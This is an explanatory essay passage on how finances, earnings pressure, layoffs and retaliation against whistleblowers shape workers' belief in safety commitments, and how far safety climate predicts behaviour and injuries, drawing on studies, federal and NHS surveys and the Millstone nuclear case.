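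Debt isn't random, and a badly run company might both borrow too much and hurt more people. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons that had little to do with safety:

- In 2004 the United States let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Injury rates fell at companies with foreign profits, compared with similar companies that had none.
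- Credit dried up in late 2007. Injury rates rose at companies that happened to have a lot of debt falling due in the next year.
- Oil prices swung widely in the 2000s. When the price was high, injury rates fell at workplaces that belonged to oil producers but had nothing to do with oil.

By the three estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would lower the injury rate by 8% to 12% of its average. Cohn and Wardlaw acknowledge weaknesses in each test. Injury trends in the two groups already differed before the credit crisis, and the oil result came from only 19 companies. The tax result stopped being statistically significant in one of two models when they compared workplaces only within the same industry. But the tests use three unrelated events and have different flaws, so their agreement is better evidence than any one result would be.

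An older study found instead that firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small and that it counted violations found by inspectors rather than injuries. A company can make work more dangerous without breaking a rule, for example by giving new staff the shortest training the law allows, which employees would notice but an inspector with a checklist might miss.

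Most injuries in these records are strains, cuts, bruises and the like, so they are weak evidence about fires and explosions. Airline accidents are a closer comparison. Cohn and Wardlaw cite two studies in which airlines with lower profit margins were more likely to have serious accidents.

### Too little money, or too little priority?

When a company short of cash cuts safety spending, the cuts are weaker evidence of insincerity than employees might think. Cohn and Wardlaw note that a company under financial pressure may turn down even projects that would pay for themselves, because the costs come now and the savings come slowly. Employees have good reason to doubt that such a company can afford its safety commitments, but they would be wrong to conclude from the cuts that its managers are hypocrites.

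Earnings targets are a better test of priorities, because managers of a company about to miss a forecast usually have some choice about what to sacrifice. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injury rates at American companies that met or just beat analysts' forecasts with rates at companies that missed or comfortably beat them. Companies that barely meet a forecast are more likely to have strained to do so.

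About one worker in 24 was injured at the companies that met or just beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others, according to OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*. That is about five more injuries a year for every thousand workers. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* reports that, after allowing for other differences, the injury rate was between 5% and 15% higher in periods when a company was under the most pressure.

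The extra injuries coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel suggest that managers under pressure may lose sight of safety because the earnings target is close and an injury seems remote. If so, managers may be sincere when they say that safety comes first, but employees are still right to expect less attention to safety near the end of a quarter.

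The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can endanger. These companies have reasons to protect workers whether or not their managers care about safety. An employee there may have a safe job but know little about what her managers would do without those pressures.

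Evidence from mining helps distinguish a shortage of money from a low priority for safety. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied American metal mines as world metal prices rose and fell. Injuries and breaches of safety rules increased substantially when the price of what a mine produced went up, which suggests that a shortage of money was not the main problem. The higher price gave the mine more cash for safety, but it also meant that each hour of stopped production cost more. Injuries fell when a price change brought a mine more cash without making its own output more valuable.

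Both motives therefore matter, and in mining the motive to produce was generally stronger. Employees who judge a company only by its budget could be badly misled in a boom, when management may hire back all five inspectors but be less willing to let them stop the line.

Outside pressure on a company can make its workplaces safer or more dangerous. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) looked at companies that had broken the terms of their loans, which gives lenders more say in how a company is run. Workplace safety got worse, and the paper attributes this to the cost-cutting that lenders demand. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) found that companies followed by more stock analysts had fewer injuries, and that their managers were more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. This doesn't contradict Caskey and Ozel, because attention from analysts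 could make a company safer in most quarters and more dangerous in the one where it is about to miss a forecast.

None of these financial studies measured what workers believed. They show that workers would often be right to grow more doubtful when money is tight or a target is near, but not how many do.

### Job security, hours and treatment by the employer

Workers also judge a safety promise by how their employer treats them in other ways. Two of the largest figures in the table above, for relationship with the supervisor and general opinion of the organisation, come from questions about trust, support and communication, not hazards. Workers may reason that a company that looks after them in small matters will also do so in dangerous ones. In the trust model, this is a judgement about benevolence.

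Long hours are a hazard as well as part of how a company treats its staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog attributes the higher injury rates at companies straining to meet forecasts partly to pace, because precautions take time, and partly to fatigue, because people who work longer may get less rest. Workers can also easily check a safety promise against their own hours. One questionnaire for truck drivers, which He and colleagues quote, includes a question about whether the driver's leader lets drivers change their schedules when they are getting too tired. Drivers can answer it from the past week's experience, without having to judge the company's values.

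Safety climate was more closely related to job demands in studies that asked industry-specific questions (−0.23) than in those that asked general ones (−0.13). Concrete questions may get better answers. But a question about tired drivers, for example, is partly about workload, so this overlap may explain some of the stronger link.

Layoffs are harder to interpret because they often coincide with other cuts. Cohn and Wardlaw link higher debt to injuries, and research they cite links it to reductions in employment. Staff at a company in financial trouble may therefore see colleagues leave at about the same time as less visible safety spending falls, so they would have some reason to treat the layoffs as a warning.

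Layoffs may also change what employees do without changing what they believe. When management lets five inspectors go, the other seven have more work and start to wonder who will be next. Dana might think that the owners sincerely want safe valves and still decide that this is a bad month to hold up a shipment. Anyone watching her would see that she had stopped asking for checks and might conclude that she no longer believed in the policy. A survey would also need to ask whether employees feel secure enough to insist that the company keep its promise. Punishing someone for raising a concern would make employees fear the same punishment if they spoke up.

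Suppose management replaced the five inspectors with contractors. The team would be back to twelve, so an outsider who checked only the headcount would see no problem. Dana would want to know whether the contractors can stop a line, whether they will still be there next month, and whether their employer fears losing the contract if they find too many faults. If the answers are bad, she has good reason to trust the new arrangement less than the old one. A survey of the plant's employees would also leave out the contractors, even though they would be doing much of the inspecting.

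Broken promises about pay or promotion are weaker evidence about valve safety, but they still count. If management promised Dana extra pay for night shifts and then didn't pay it, she has seen it break its word to save money, and she might reasonably expect the same when a valve check becomes expensive. But a company that is stingy with wages might still be strict about valves, because an explosion could ruin its owners in a way that an unpaid bonus could not.

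### Unhappy staff, spending for show and teams without power

Temperament doesn't seem to be the main reason employees rate staffing and safety low, though some people who are unhappy at work may rate everything low. Payne and colleagues report a correlation of −0.18 between neuroticism, a tendency to worry and get upset, and a person's view of safety climate, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation. In the pooled data of He and colleagues, personality accounted for 12% of the variation in perceptions, while features of the workplace accounted for 43%.

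But a cheerful person can still resent her employer, and that resentment may affect her answers about safety. The biggest contributor to that 43% was workers' general opinion of how their organisation is run. This could be because well-run companies are also safer, or because people who like their company praise everything about it. Relationships at work explained 82% of the variation in perceived safety climate, which is so high that the two sets of questions probably measure partly the same feeling.

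Individual moods don't fully explain the link between job demands and safety climate, since the correlation is still −0.23 when researchers average the answers by team. But that figure comes from only six samples, and a whole team can share a grievance. Zohar and Polachek provide stronger evidence, because supervisors were chosen at random to receive feedback and the hazards were scored by outside auditors who didn't know which teams had received it. Mood also doesn't affect the financial data in the studies that use company accounts. It might affect the injury logs if unhappy workers report more, but the under-reporting described earlier suggests that the logs miss more injuries than mood adds.

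Safety spending can also be for show. A company that wants to please customers or a regulator will buy things those people can see. By the formula above, such spending is weak evidence of commitment, because an uncommitted company would do it too. Staff can spot it more easily than outsiders because they know whether the new gas detectors work, whether anyone has been trained to use them, and whether there is a budget for spare parts.

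Surveys of workers' opinions can't separate useful spending from show, because a convincing show would also raise the scores. Caskey and Ozel provide some indirect evidence that the money isn't all for show. They found that at companies straining to meet forecasts, larger cuts in discretionary spending went along with more injuries. *COVID and workplace safety*, a 2022 study, found that the safety capabilities a company already had when the pandemic began did more to limit infections at work than its ability to finance new investment. So a sudden burst of spending after years of neglect may be sincere and still not do much good for a while, and staff who stay sceptical aren't necessarily being unfair.

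A well-funded safety team may also lack the authority to use its resources. The high correlation for control over the job (0.44) weakly suggests that authority affects belief, but it comes from only four samples and concerns control over your own work, not the power to stop someone else's. The mining results fit this concern better, because mines became more dangerous in the periods when they could most easily have paid for safety, but they don't show who was allowed to stop production.

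A company with enough plants could learn more by experiment. It could randomly divide its plants into four groups, then hire extra inspectors in the first, let existing inspectors stop a line without asking in the second, do both in the third, and change nothing in the fourth. A year later, it could compare what inspectors think of the promise with the number of overdue checks. If extra staff reduce the backlog but inspectors remain as doubtful as before, they never thought money was the main problem.

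## How does the treatment of people who raise concerns change what others believe?

When Tom wrote to head office about the overdue valve checks, his colleagues waited to see what would happen. The backlog stayed as it was, and a month later Tom started on night shifts. Either outcome could persuade his colleague Dana not to report the next fault she finds, because she might fear retaliation or doubt that a report would change anything.

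### Fear and futility

Morrison and Milliken (2000) tried to explain in *Organizational silence* why whole workforces, rather than a few timid people, hold back information about problems. In *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version, they put much of the blame on managers' dislike of bad news from below. A manager who assumes that staff are self-interested will treat an objection to a new policy as resistance to change, so staff stop objecting. They also become less committed to the company, which seems to confirm the manager's assumption. Top management may then mistake their silence for agreement.

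The research on how the treatment of people who raise concerns changes what others believe is mostly theory. Morrison and Milliken report that 85% of the working MBA students they interviewed had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work, but most people with a few years' experience could probably say the same. Milliken and two colleagues also studied 40 employees and found that most had kept concerns from their supervisors. The third most common reason for staying silent was the belief that speaking up would make no difference, according to NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence*.

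Futility carried more weight in a much larger survey. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, surveyed nearly 72,000 of them in 2010, and 58% replied. It asked what would affect their decision to report a safety danger, fraud or other wrongdoing. The table shows some of the answers, from the board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011).

| Concern | Share who said it would affect their decision to some or a great extent |
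|---|---|
| Not having enough proof | 74% |
| Nothing would be done about it | 54% |
| Damage to relationships with co-workers | 41% |
| Retaliation of a kind not on the list | 39% |
| Suspension, demotion or dismissal | 37% |
| Losing a promotion | 31% |

The Merit Systems Protection Board concluded that employees care more about whether the agency will act than about what will happen to them. That conclusion may be too strong, because the questionnaire split the fear of management into eight items, from dismissal to missing out on training, and the share of employees who feared at least one of them could be well above 54%. In another question, 62% said that protection from reprisal would matter to them, but 80% wanted their identity kept confidential, and the obvious reason to want that is to avoid reprisal.

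England's National Health Service asks its staff separately whether they feel safe raising concerns and whether they are confident the concerns will be addressed. The NHS Staff Survey's *National Results* cover more than 760,000 people who worked there in autumn 2025. About 60.3% felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, and 47.6% were confident that their organisation would address the concern, according to Health Business' *NHS Staff Survey results published*. Both figures had fallen by between one and two points in a year. The difference means that at least 12.7% of staff felt safe to speak up but weren't confident that their organisation would act. The gap is wider for safety concerns. About 71% would feel secure raising them, but only 55.5% were confident of a response, according to Patient Safety Learning.

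If Dana is afraid, the company can let her report anonymously, discipline supervisors who punish people, and have someone outside her chain of command review any change to her job. These measures won't help if she thinks nobody has time to check the valve. In that case, she needs to see an inspector check it or hear why it can wait. A company that assumes its staff are afraid, when they actually think reporting is pointless, may spend a lot on a confidential hotline that they don't call.

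The remedies can also conflict, since it is harder to tell someone what happened to her report if she made it anonymously. The plant could address this by posting a list of reported faults, without names, showing what management did about each one. Dana's colleagues would see the list too, so they could learn that reporting works without first reporting a fault themselves.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

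Some staff keep quiet even where no manager has punished anyone. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) examined what employees take for granted about speaking up, using four studies that began with interviews at a large corporation. It found that these beliefs could deter people even from making suggestions that would help the company.

*Implicit voice theories* (2012), a reader's summary of the research, lists five of these beliefs. Employees assume that the boss identifies with the current way of working and will take criticism of it personally. They think they need solid data or a solution before speaking up, and that they shouldn't go over the boss's head or embarrass the boss in front of others. They also expect speaking up to hurt their careers. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* notes that breaking these rules sometimes feels inappropriate rather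 than frightening.

The belief that people need solid data before raising a concern is consistent with the federal survey, in which lack of proof was the most common worry. This belief is especially harmful in safety work. Dana can't prove that an overdue valve is faulty without the check she is asking for. The Merit Systems Protection Board recommends that managers tell staff a reasonable suspicion is enough, and that they thank people whose suspicions turn out to be wrong.

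These rules also make it harder to judge a company by its employees' silence. *Context, Implicit Theories, and Silence Motives* describes a proposal that the rules are rooted in early socialisation, which would mean that a new inspector could arrive with them on her first day. If she says nothing about a worn gasket, her silence may have more to do with her upbringing or her last employer than with her current one. A manager who has never punished anybody may therefore still have to ask repeatedly for bad news before he gets any.

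### What colleagues learn from one case

Suppose Tom's move to night shifts was innocent. The night team had lost an inspector to illness, Tom was the only one qualified to replace her, and the manager had decided on the move before the letter arrived. The manager can't easily explain this without discussing a colleague's health. If Tom disputes the move, the company's lawyers will probably advise the manager to say nothing. The other inspectors know only about the letter, the date of the move and Tom's account.

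Dismissals are even harder to judge. Employers usually keep disciplinary records confidential, and someone dismissed for poor work may believe it was for complaining. An employer who wants to punish a complainer can usually find a late report or a missed meeting to cite as the reason, so to colleagues the dismissal would look much like one for poor work.

Staff can also see retaliation where there is none, because setbacks are common. Morrison and Milliken give the example of someone who voices dissent and then misses an expected promotion. Colleagues connect the two, the story spreads, and soon many people believe that the company punishes dissent. Suppose that each year at a fair company, one employee in ten has a setback, such as a missed promotion or an unwanted transfer, and five employees raise concerns. The chance that at least one of the five has a setback is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. So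 in about two years out of five, staff would see something that looks like retaliation at a company that never retaliates. Employees who kept quiet would have setbacks too, but colleagues would have no reason to see those as retaliation.

A large company could answer some of these suspicions with figures. If 200 people raised concerns last year, and one in ten comparable employees had a setback, about 20 of the 200 should have had one. If 40 did, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The company could publish this comparison without naming anyone, ideally after an outsider had counted the cases. The comparison wouldn't be conclusive, because some employees who expect to be dismissed may raise a concern first in the hope of protection. It would also miss any retaliation that leaves no record, such as colleagues who stop talking to someone.

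Surveys of US federal staff suggest that suspicion of retaliation has some basis. In 2010 about 400 of more than 40,000 respondents, or 1%, told the Merit Systems Protection Board that managers had punished or threatened them in the past year for reporting something. But most employees had nothing to report. Among people who had reported wrongdoing and thought they had been identified as the source, the figure was 36%, compared with 37% in 1992. That figure is more relevant to employees deciding whether to put their name to a complaint.

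These are employees' own accounts, and some of them may have mistaken an ordinary transfer for a reprisal. The survey probably also misses the worst cases, because someone who had lost a federal job could be in the sample only after getting it back or finding another. For that reason, the report calls it odd that about 9% of those who perceived reprisals said they had been fired. The most common complaints were milder. About 64% said colleagues or managers had shunned them, 54% reported verbal harassment or intimidation, and 46% had been given less desirable or less important duties, as Tom may have been.

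Mistreatment also affects employees who only witness it. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2023) used a 2021 survey about banned practices, including retaliation, discrimination and nepotism. On a 16-item scale, 64% of staff who had neither seen nor experienced any of these practices were engaged in their work, compared with 33% of those who had only seen them and 16% of those who had experienced them. Employees who had seen several of the practices but experienced none were more likely to want to leave than employees who had experienced one.

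Unhappy employees may be quicker to notice wrongdoing, so observing it may not explain the whole difference. The exact figures are also somewhat uncertain, because the 2021 dataset was revised in September 2025 and, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Already Existing Reports that used the Original Merit Principles Survey 2021 Data*, the 2023 report will not be updated to match.

### Does legal protection help?

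A law against retaliation can reassure Dana only if it covers what she plans to do, she knows about it, and she believes someone will enforce it. US federal employees have had such a law since 1978, so surveys of them are a reasonable way to examine each condition.

The law covers less than many employees probably assume. It bans retaliatory "personnel actions" such as demotions, transfers and poor appraisals, but not shunning, which was the most common complaint in 2010. The courts had also ruled that telling a wrongdoer about his own misconduct didn't count as a protected disclosure, so an employee who followed the unspoken rule against going over her boss's head could lose her protection by raising his misconduct with him directly. Congress changed that in 2012. Other sectors have gaps too. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the main state law protecting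 staff at frontier AI developers covered only reports of lawbreaking, not of legal but dangerous conduct.

Awareness of the federal law has improved a lot. In 1992, 79% of employees said their agency had not specifically informed them of their rights if they suffered retaliation. In 2010, in response to a slightly different question, 55% agreed that their agency had educated them about those rights and 24% disagreed. Among people who perceived reprisals, the share who took no action fell from 45% to 26%. Yet people identified as having reported a concern were about as likely as before to perceive a reprisal or a threat, so better-informed employees don't seem to have been much safer.

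Of employees who said their agency had taught them their rights, 74% thought the protections were adequate, compared with 14% of those who said it hadn't. Training may have caused some of this difference, but agencies that train people may also treat them better, and employees who like their agency may be more likely to say both that it trained them and that the protections are adequate. If training does raise confidence, it could also expose more people to reprisal by persuading them to come forward when the chance of reprisal is still one in three.

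Official encouragement didn't convince everyone that reporting was safe, either. In 2010, 63% of federal employees agreed that their agency actively encouraged them to report wrongdoing, but only 42% felt they could do so without worrying that it would make their lives harder, and just 22% expected praise. The same people answered both questions, and their answers again show a gap between espoused and enacted policy.

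Employees can also lose trust in legal protections that remain in force. In late 2025, only 22.5% of federal employees surveyed by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, were confident that they could report a suspected violation without retribution. The figure in the government's own 2024 survey was 71.9%, according to *Federal workforce unhappy, disengaged, new survey finds* (2026), a reposted news story. The two surveys aren't directly comparable. The later one was open to any permanent career employee, and 11,083 chose to take part, according to the Partnership's *2025 Public Service Viewpoint Survey Methodology*, so angry employees may have been more likely to respond. The gap of almost 50 points probably reflects some real loss of confidence after a year of cuts and restructuring, but how much is unknown.

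The NHS relies partly on Freedom to Speak Up Guardians rather than law. Its hospitals and other bodies appoint these guardians, and staff can approach them when they don't want to go to their manager. *Nine out of ten guardians would recommend role to others* (2025), from the National Guardian's Office, reports that many guardians lack enough protected time to meet workers and handle cases, and that some lack funding and workspace. The national office was due to close in March 2026 and pass its core functions to NHS England. Staff may well judge the guardians as Dana judges the inspection team, by whether management gives them the time and money to do their job.

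### Why more reports can be a good sign

A rise in complaints, which tends to worry managers, can mean that there are more problems or that staff are reporting a larger share of them. If one plant has 100 faults and staff report 20% of them, management gets 20 reports. If another has 40 faults and staff report 60%, management gets 24. A director who ranked the plants by complaints would send auditors to the second plant first, even though it is safer and its managers know about more than half of its faults.

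Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies, all obtained from one provider of reporting systems. Companies with more reports went on to have fewer and smaller material lawsuits and government fines.

The effects are modest at first and grow over time. In a summary of an earlier version of the study, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch compared companies one standard deviation apart in their use of internal reporting systems. The more active company had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. Companies with more internal reports didn't have more reports to regulators,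 so employees who complained internally don't seem to have been about to complain externally.

Companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits, which suggests that managers learned of problems early enough to fix some of them. If reports simply reflected the amount of misconduct, these companies should have had more lawsuits. However, Stubben and Welch also found that heavy users of the reporting systems were more profitable and, in a subsample of large companies, better governed. Good management could encourage employees to report and keep the company out of court for other reasons. The lawsuit result also doesn't measure accidents, and most of the report categories they describe, such as harassment, theft and accounting, have little to do with explosions.

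A reporting system can also do harm if the company doesn't act on the reports. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment in which misconduct was punished mildly and hesitantly, as the researchers believe it usually is in practice. They warn that such a system can make a company where misconduct is common look compliant. Tom's plant could install a hotline and report the number of calls to its board without anyone checking the valves.

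The number of reports means little on its own. A director would learn more from how many reports management acted on, how quickly, and whether the same people report again. Someone who reports a second fault after seeing how management handled the first probably thinks reporting was worth the trouble.

### Millstone

Tom and Dana lack what the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls a safety-conscious work environment. In such a workplace, staff feel free to raise safety concerns with their managers or the regulator without fear of retaliation, and managers deal with those concerns promptly and tell people the outcome. The definition addresses both the fear of retaliation and the belief that speaking up is pointless. In the 1990s the regulator had to decide what to do about a plant that fell far short of this standard.

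The Millstone power station in Connecticut had three reactors, operated by a subsidiary of Northeast Utilities. In 1993 the regulator fined the company over its treatment of Paul Blanch, an engineer who had raised safety concerns. Another engineer, George Galatis, objected that workers refuelling the oldest reactor were moving its whole core of hot fuel into a storage pool sooner than the rules allowed. He pressed managers for years before going to the regulator, and in March 1996 *Time* magazine put the story on its cover. By the end of that month all three reactors were shut.

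The regulator's staff found in a review that Millstone had for years been an unhealthy workplace that did not tolerate dissent. In October 1996 the regulator ordered the company to produce a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and to pay for an independent third party to oversee it. The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants, which the regulator approved. The consultants interviewed staff repeatedly, watched how managers handled complaints, and reported their findings publicly. The company also surveyed the workforce itself.

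To get permission to restart, the company therefore had to repair equipment and also show that employees were willing to raise concerns, and that both line managers and a separate employee concerns programme dealt with those concerns properly. The regulator allowed one reactor to restart in 1998 and a second in 1999. The company permanently closed the oldest reactor.

Millstone shows that a regulator can make staff belief a condition of operating and have someone other than the employer check it. It also suggests that belief can recover after years of bad treatment, though only with a great deal of effort. Morrison and Milliken warn that staff who distrust a system may be cynical when managers suddenly ask for their views. Millstone's managers also faced a financial pressure that a poster campaign doesn't create, because they couldn't sell any electricity until they had satisfied the regulator.

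The case can't show which measure worked. The company replaced senior managers, spent heavily on repairs, set up new channels for complaints and accepted outside oversight at about the same time, and there was no similar plant without these changes to compare it with. The case also can't show how staff would have felt about managers who listened without being forced to.

Another problem with the staff surveys was that employees who still distrusted their managers had good reason to give reassuring answers. Everyone at Millstone knew that the reactors might not restart if employees said they were afraid to raise concerns, and a plant that never restarted would need far fewer employees. Interviews and direct observation by the consultants would have caught some of this. A better test would have been to keep asking the same questions for several years after the restart, when an honest answer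 no longer put anyone's job at risk.

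## Does staff belief predict compliance and accidents?

Workers who think their managers take safety seriously tend to follow safety rules more and have fewer injuries, though the link is moderate for behaviour and weak for injuries. Part of the link with injuries arises because people think worse of safety at their company after someone gets hurt. Nearly all of this research measures safety climate rather than belief in a particular published commitment, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens when staff stop believing a promise.

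### How belief could prevent an accident

Suppose Dana, an inspector, sees her supervisor stop a line because a valve check is overdue. She concludes that he will back her if she asks him to do the same next month. That gives her a reason to do every check properly and report the faults she finds. If the other inspectors reason the same way, the plant will replace more worn valves before they fail.

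Zohar's theory, which Beus and colleagues build on, has much the same steps. Workers' expectations about which behaviour managers will reward affect what they do, which in turn affects how often people get hurt. Speaking up matters as well as following rules, since an inspector can obey every rule and still fail to report a crack that no rule mentions.

A chain this long produces a weak correlation between its two ends, even if every step is real. Suppose belief correlates at 0.5 with motivation, motivation at 0.5 with safe behaviour, and safe behaviour at −0.3 with accidents. If belief affects accidents in no other way, the correlation between them will be

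0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.3) = −0.075

These numbers are invented, but they show why we shouldn't expect a survey to forecast accidents well. Other causes, such as old machinery, a new product or bad luck, can also affect each step.

### Do people who believe it behave more safely?

Pooled studies suggest that safety knowledge and motivation are most closely related to how safely people work, with safety climate close behind. But many studies ask the same workers about both the company and their own conduct, which tends to inflate the correlation between the two.

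Fewer studies have used observers to record behaviour. In Zohar and Luria's 36 plants, described earlier, the correlation between a work group's climate and its observed behaviour was 0.38. An earlier study of road builders by Glendon and Litherland (2000) found no link, but its observers watched for only five minutes at a time on a single day, which may have been too little to score behaviour reliably.

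Cooper and Phillips (2004) collected far more observations for *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, a study of a British packaging plant with 540 staff that was starting a programme to improve safe behaviour. The company trained 48 employees to observe their own work groups with a checklist for 10 to 20 minutes every working day. These observers marked a behaviour as safe only if everyone in the group was doing it safely. Staff filled in a safety climate survey at the start and again a year later, and Cooper and Phillips compared the results for six departments.

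In both surveys, departments with more favourable views of safety also behaved more safely. Answers to one group of questions, covering managers' attitudes and actions, risk, the pace of work and training, had a correlation with observed behaviour of 0.88 in the first survey and 0.90 in the second. These correlations are very high for this field, but with only six departments, an observed correlation of 0.88 is compatible with a true one from about 0.24 to 0.99. Two of the six departments were groups of offices, which observers scored at 74% and 78% safe at the first survey, compared with 27% for the casting department. Office workers have fewer hazards to complain about and fewer ways to break a rule, so the type of work could explain much of the link.

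If belief drives behaviour, the departments where opinion improved most over the year should also have improved most in behaviour. Cooper and Phillips found a correlation of 0.56 between the two changes, which was not statistically significant. In the coating department, opinion rose slightly while behaviour got slightly worse. They concluded that the path from safety climate to behaviour to accidents is less clear than researchers commonly assume.

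I would put less weight on this than they do.

With six departments, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so a correlation of 0.56 does not show that the two changes are unrelated. The checklists also changed during the year. When a department had performed a behaviour perfectly for ten weeks, staff replaced it on the checklist with one that still caused trouble, so a department's score could fall even as it improved. This may be why scores were lower in the later stages of the programme even though reported accidents fell from 63 in the first stage to 46 in the fourth.

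Cooper and Phillips's advice is still sensible. They want companies to work on unsafe conditions and behaviour before they work on what people think, and to use surveys to find out where changes are needed. If Dana's managers want her to think better of them, they should start by checking the valves rather than running a campaign about trust.

### Do they have fewer injuries?

Many studies of safety climate and injuries survey workers about safety, then count injuries from the previous year or two. These studies can't show that poor climate leads to injuries, because the injuries came first. Beus and colleagues therefore separated studies that counted injuries before the survey from those that counted them afterwards, and left out any where the order was unclear. They also separated individuals' views from the shared views of groups, which ranged from work teams to whole sites.

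The table gives their main results, corrected for measurement error in the questionnaires. A negative figure means that better opinions go with fewer injuries.

| What came first | What came later | Correlation | Samples | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | An individual's view of safety | −0.16 | 32 | 16,011 people |
| Injuries | A group's safety climate | −0.29 | 10 | 251 groups |
| A group's safety climate | Injuries | −0.24 | 11 | 448 groups |
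| Injuries | A group's view of management's commitment | −0.22 | 6 | 120 groups |
| A group's view of management's commitment | Injuries | −0.30 | 10 | 431 groups |

For groups, injuries predicted later climate slightly better (−0.29) than climate predicted later injuries (−0.24), but the gap is too small to matter with so few groups. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke (2006) had found the opposite, with a correlation of −0.22 when the injuries came first and −0.33 when they came afterwards. Clarke had mixed individuals with groups, which may account for the difference. Taken together, the evidence suggests that injuries and climate each predict the other about equally well.

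The comparison is also somewhat unfair to climate because some questionnaires include items on how dangerous the job is, which measure the work more than the company's priorities. A roofer can think his job is risky even if he thinks his employer is excellent. People who have seen injuries rate their job as riskier, so these items strengthen the link between past injuries and survey scores. In the studies where injuries came first, an average of 28% of the questionnaire items were off-topic in this or some other way, compared with 4% in the studies where climate came first. Without those items, the figure of −0.29 might have been closer to zero.

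The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to published commitments, because they concern whether staff think management is committed to safety. Unlike in the rows above, belief predicted later injuries better than injuries predicted later belief. This belief was also the only part of climate whose link with later injuries appeared to hold across settings, with an estimated range of −0.41 to −0.18. For climate as a whole, the range was −0.65 to 0.18, so in some workplaces a better climate probably doesn't go with fewer injuries.

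Other parts of the questionnaires were worse at predicting injuries. Groups that rated safety communication highly went on to have slightly more injuries (0.19), and so did groups that rated safety procedures highly. Each figure comes from only four samples and 96 groups, so neither is good evidence that talking about safety is harmful, but they don't support the idea that more communication is enough. High ratings of managers' safety practices only weakly predicted fewer injuries (−0.09). This is harder to explain, because staff ought to base their view of management's commitment on those practices. With six samples, it may just be noise.

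Survey results also go out of date. The link between safety climate and later injuries was weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, and the length of that period accounted for 39% of the differences between results. This is plausible, since a plant can change its managers or machinery within a year. The effect of past injuries on climate didn't fade in the same way. Beus and colleagues suggest that because injuries are rare, people remember them for a long time.

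Most of the evidence concerns fairly minor harm. Only two samples, totalling 50 groups, cover safety climate and later injuries serious enough that American employers must record them. The correlation was −0.08, but this estimate is too uncertain to show whether belief predicts serious injuries less well than minor ones.

### Could the danger explain both?

Measuring belief before the injuries happen helps, but it doesn't prove that low belief causes injuries. Suppose Dana's plant has an old press that injures someone every few months. The injuries lower the workers' opinion of management, and the press keeps injuring people after the survey. The workers' low opinion would then predict the later injuries even though it didn't cause them.

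A rough calculation suggests that this could matter a lot. Past injuries correlate with a group's climate at −0.29. If a group's injuries in one year correlate at 0.6 with its injuries in the next, which is an invented but reasonable figure, climate would correlate with the next year's injuries at

−0.29 × 0.6 = −0.17

even if it had no effect on them. That is about 70% of the −0.24 in the table. To find out how much is left, researchers would have to compare groups with similar injury records and different opinions of management.

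The sizes of the correlations also suggest that belief reflects danger as well as affecting it. Before correction for measurement error, climate correlated with later injuries at −0.22, and in Zohar and Luria's study it correlated with observed behaviour at 0.38. If climate affected injuries only through behaviour, behaviour would have to correlate with injuries at −0.22 / 0.38, or −0.58. That is a very strong correlation for something as rare and random as an injury, and Cooper and Phillips found no significant link between observed behaviour and lost-time accidents at their plant. The two correlations come from different workplaces, so this is only a rough check. But it suggests that workers who rate safety poorly are partly reporting worn equipment and short staffing, which would lead to injuries whatever workers believed.

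A manager needs to know whether Dana's doubts cause accidents or reflect the state of the valves. Persuading her would help if her doubts cause accidents, but if they reflect the valves, it would make the plant no safer and would remove a useful warning. The cause matters less to an outsider who only wants to know which plants are dangerous, because her doubts are informative either way.

### What does a correlation of −0.2 reveal about one plant?

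Suppose there are 200 plants like Dana's, each with 100 workers. The plants average 4 injuries a year each, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 between plants, and the correlation between climate and injuries is −0.2. Squaring the correlation gives 0.04, so climate accounts for 4% of the variation in injuries.

Suppose a survey puts Dana's plant one standard deviation below average on climate. The expected number of injuries next year is

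4 + (0.2 × 1 × 2.2) = 4.4

instead of 4. Without the survey, the best forecast would have been somewhere between 0 and 8 injuries. With it, the forecast is somewhere between 0 and 9. The survey has told the plant's insurer almost nothing about how many people will get hurt there next year.

Safety climate is also a weak guide to which of two plants will have more injuries. If you pick two plants at random, the one with the worse climate will have more injuries about 56% of the time. A company that uses this comparison to decide which plant to close and which to reward will be wrong almost as often as right.

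Across all 200 plants, though, the survey is useful. The 40 plants with the worst climate scores would average about 4.6 injuries a year and the 40 with the best about 3.4, a difference of around 50 injuries a year in total. A regulator who can't inspect every plant would do better to start with the 40 worst than to choose at random. But she couldn't assume that raising their scores would prevent those 50 injuries, because the correlation doesn't show what caused them.

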